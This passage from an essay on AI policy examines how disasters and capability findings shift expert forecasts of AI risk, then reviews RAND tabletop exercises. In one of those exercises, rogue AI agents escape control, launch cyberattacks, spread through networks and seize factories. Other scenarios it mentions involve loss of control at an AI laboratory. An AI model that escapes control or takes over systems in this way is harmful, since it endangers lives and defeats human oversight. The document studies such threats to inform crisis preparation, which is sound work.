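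When forecasts took the same amount of time, the two disasters and the evaluators' finding about capability moved the sceptics by similar amounts. In the ten-minute forecasts, the figures were 0.32% for the disasters and 0.25% for the finding. In the hour-long forecasts, they were 1.3% and 1.0%. However, an appendix to the study gives a different hour-long figure for the finding, a median rise from 0.1% to only 0.25%. If that is correct, the disasters were more persuasive.

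The study therefore does not show that deaths are weak evidence. It also does not show that deaths alone would persuade anyone, because the hour-long question about two disasters required AI to have acted autonomously or made possible some harm that could not have happened without major advances in the technology. The instructions excluded AI drones in Ukraine, since similar violence could plausibly have happened without AI. For a disaster to count, more than 80% of a panel of researchers would have to agree that recent AI was necessary for it.

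A strike like the one on Minab would fail this test even if it killed 100,000 people, because an old database entry can send a missile to the wrong building without any recent AI. The forecasts assume that experts have already agreed on what caused the disaster, which is usually what people dispute after a military accident. Sceptics who learned that AI had caused such a disaster would learn about its capabilities as well as the death toll.

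The median concerned expert's answers are harder to interpret, because the estimated risk after the two disasters rose to 37% in the ten-minute version but fell to 17% in the hour-long one. Rosenberg and colleagues found a similar disagreement about the evaluators' finding. Some concerned experts thought the finding would reduce the risk, partly because it would prompt governments to act. One would have lowered their estimate from 60% to 3%, mainly because they thought an AI would most likely reveal such abilities only if it was safe. Gwern's complaint that a warning shot is a conclusion applies here too, since well-informed people could draw opposite conclusions from the same finding.

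Each group had 11 people, so each median is one person's answer, and small differences between these figures mean little. The forecasts are also from early 2023, and AI has since become far more capable. The study is more useful for showing how people change their minds. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether other superforecasters would become more worried. Their views would not have changed at all if alignment researchers had become less worried. If defence officials are similar, a general's account of an AI failure might persuade them more than the same account from an AI laboratory.

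People whose beliefs about the risk change only a little can still strongly support action. One sceptic argued that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. Three of the six concerned experts who lowered their estimates during the project did so because policymakers and the public had become more attentive after the release of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, even though nobody had died.

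### Officials in a simulated crisis

RAND, an American research organisation, has run exercises to see what officials and analysts would ask for in an AI emergency. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that began in spring 2025. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts, played the president's senior national security advisers.

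The exercise opened with a cyberattack on American vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, about a sixth of the toll at Minab, and nobody knew who was responsible. After the players discussed how to respond, the organisers moved the story forward a week and revealed that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories.

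Before the players learned the cause, their advice depended almost entirely on who or what they suspected. If China had attacked, they saw an act of war and wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan. If terrorists were to blame, they wanted a coalition that included China. If an AI had escaped control, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They could not prepare for a confrontation with China and seek its close cooperation at the same time, so they asked for better ways to trace an attack and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

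The players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. Smith and colleagues list three priorities that emerged from the discussions: the ability to analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly, infrastructure that could survive an attack, and a detailed response plan written in advance. The list does not include limits on developing frontier models, even though the players knew by the end that AI agents had caused the crisis.

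Most of these requests were for better emergency procedures, close to level 2. Some players also suggested building physical shutdown switches into dangerous machines, and a law requiring them would cover many civilian products and approach level 4. In two of the exercises, players raised concerns about security and civil rights, and doubted that the government could coordinate so many companies.

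The players' focus on containment partly reflects the design of the game. They were advising a president during an attack and had no power to pass laws, and the organisers wanted to learn which capabilities and plans the players lacked. Legislators facing lobbyists a year later, with the danger apparently over, might want something quite different. Smith and colleagues expect American policy on very advanced AI to develop mainly through crises and particular incidents, so they want the government to prepare for them.

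The organisers also told the players the cause after one week. An exercise closer to the Minab case would leave the players with contradictory leaks, a contractor's denial and a classified report.

Other exercises involve different dangers. RAND's Rich Girven counts 52 runs of nine scenarios within about a year. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, ran ten exercises with 119 people on the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, held exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which senior officials faced criminals exploiting a government-backed model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, complicated by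 signs of foreign interference.

These scenarios start from dangers that AI safety researchers already worry about, and none begins with an army's own AI killing the wrong people. The players therefore did not first have to decide whether the accident was related to frontier AI.

Experiments on American national security practitioners, which the MIT political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg presented at a Cato Institute event, come closer to the right setting. The use of AI by either side's forces significantly affected the practitioners' decisions in a crisis between states. But those decisions were about using force, not about what the law should require of AI afterwards.
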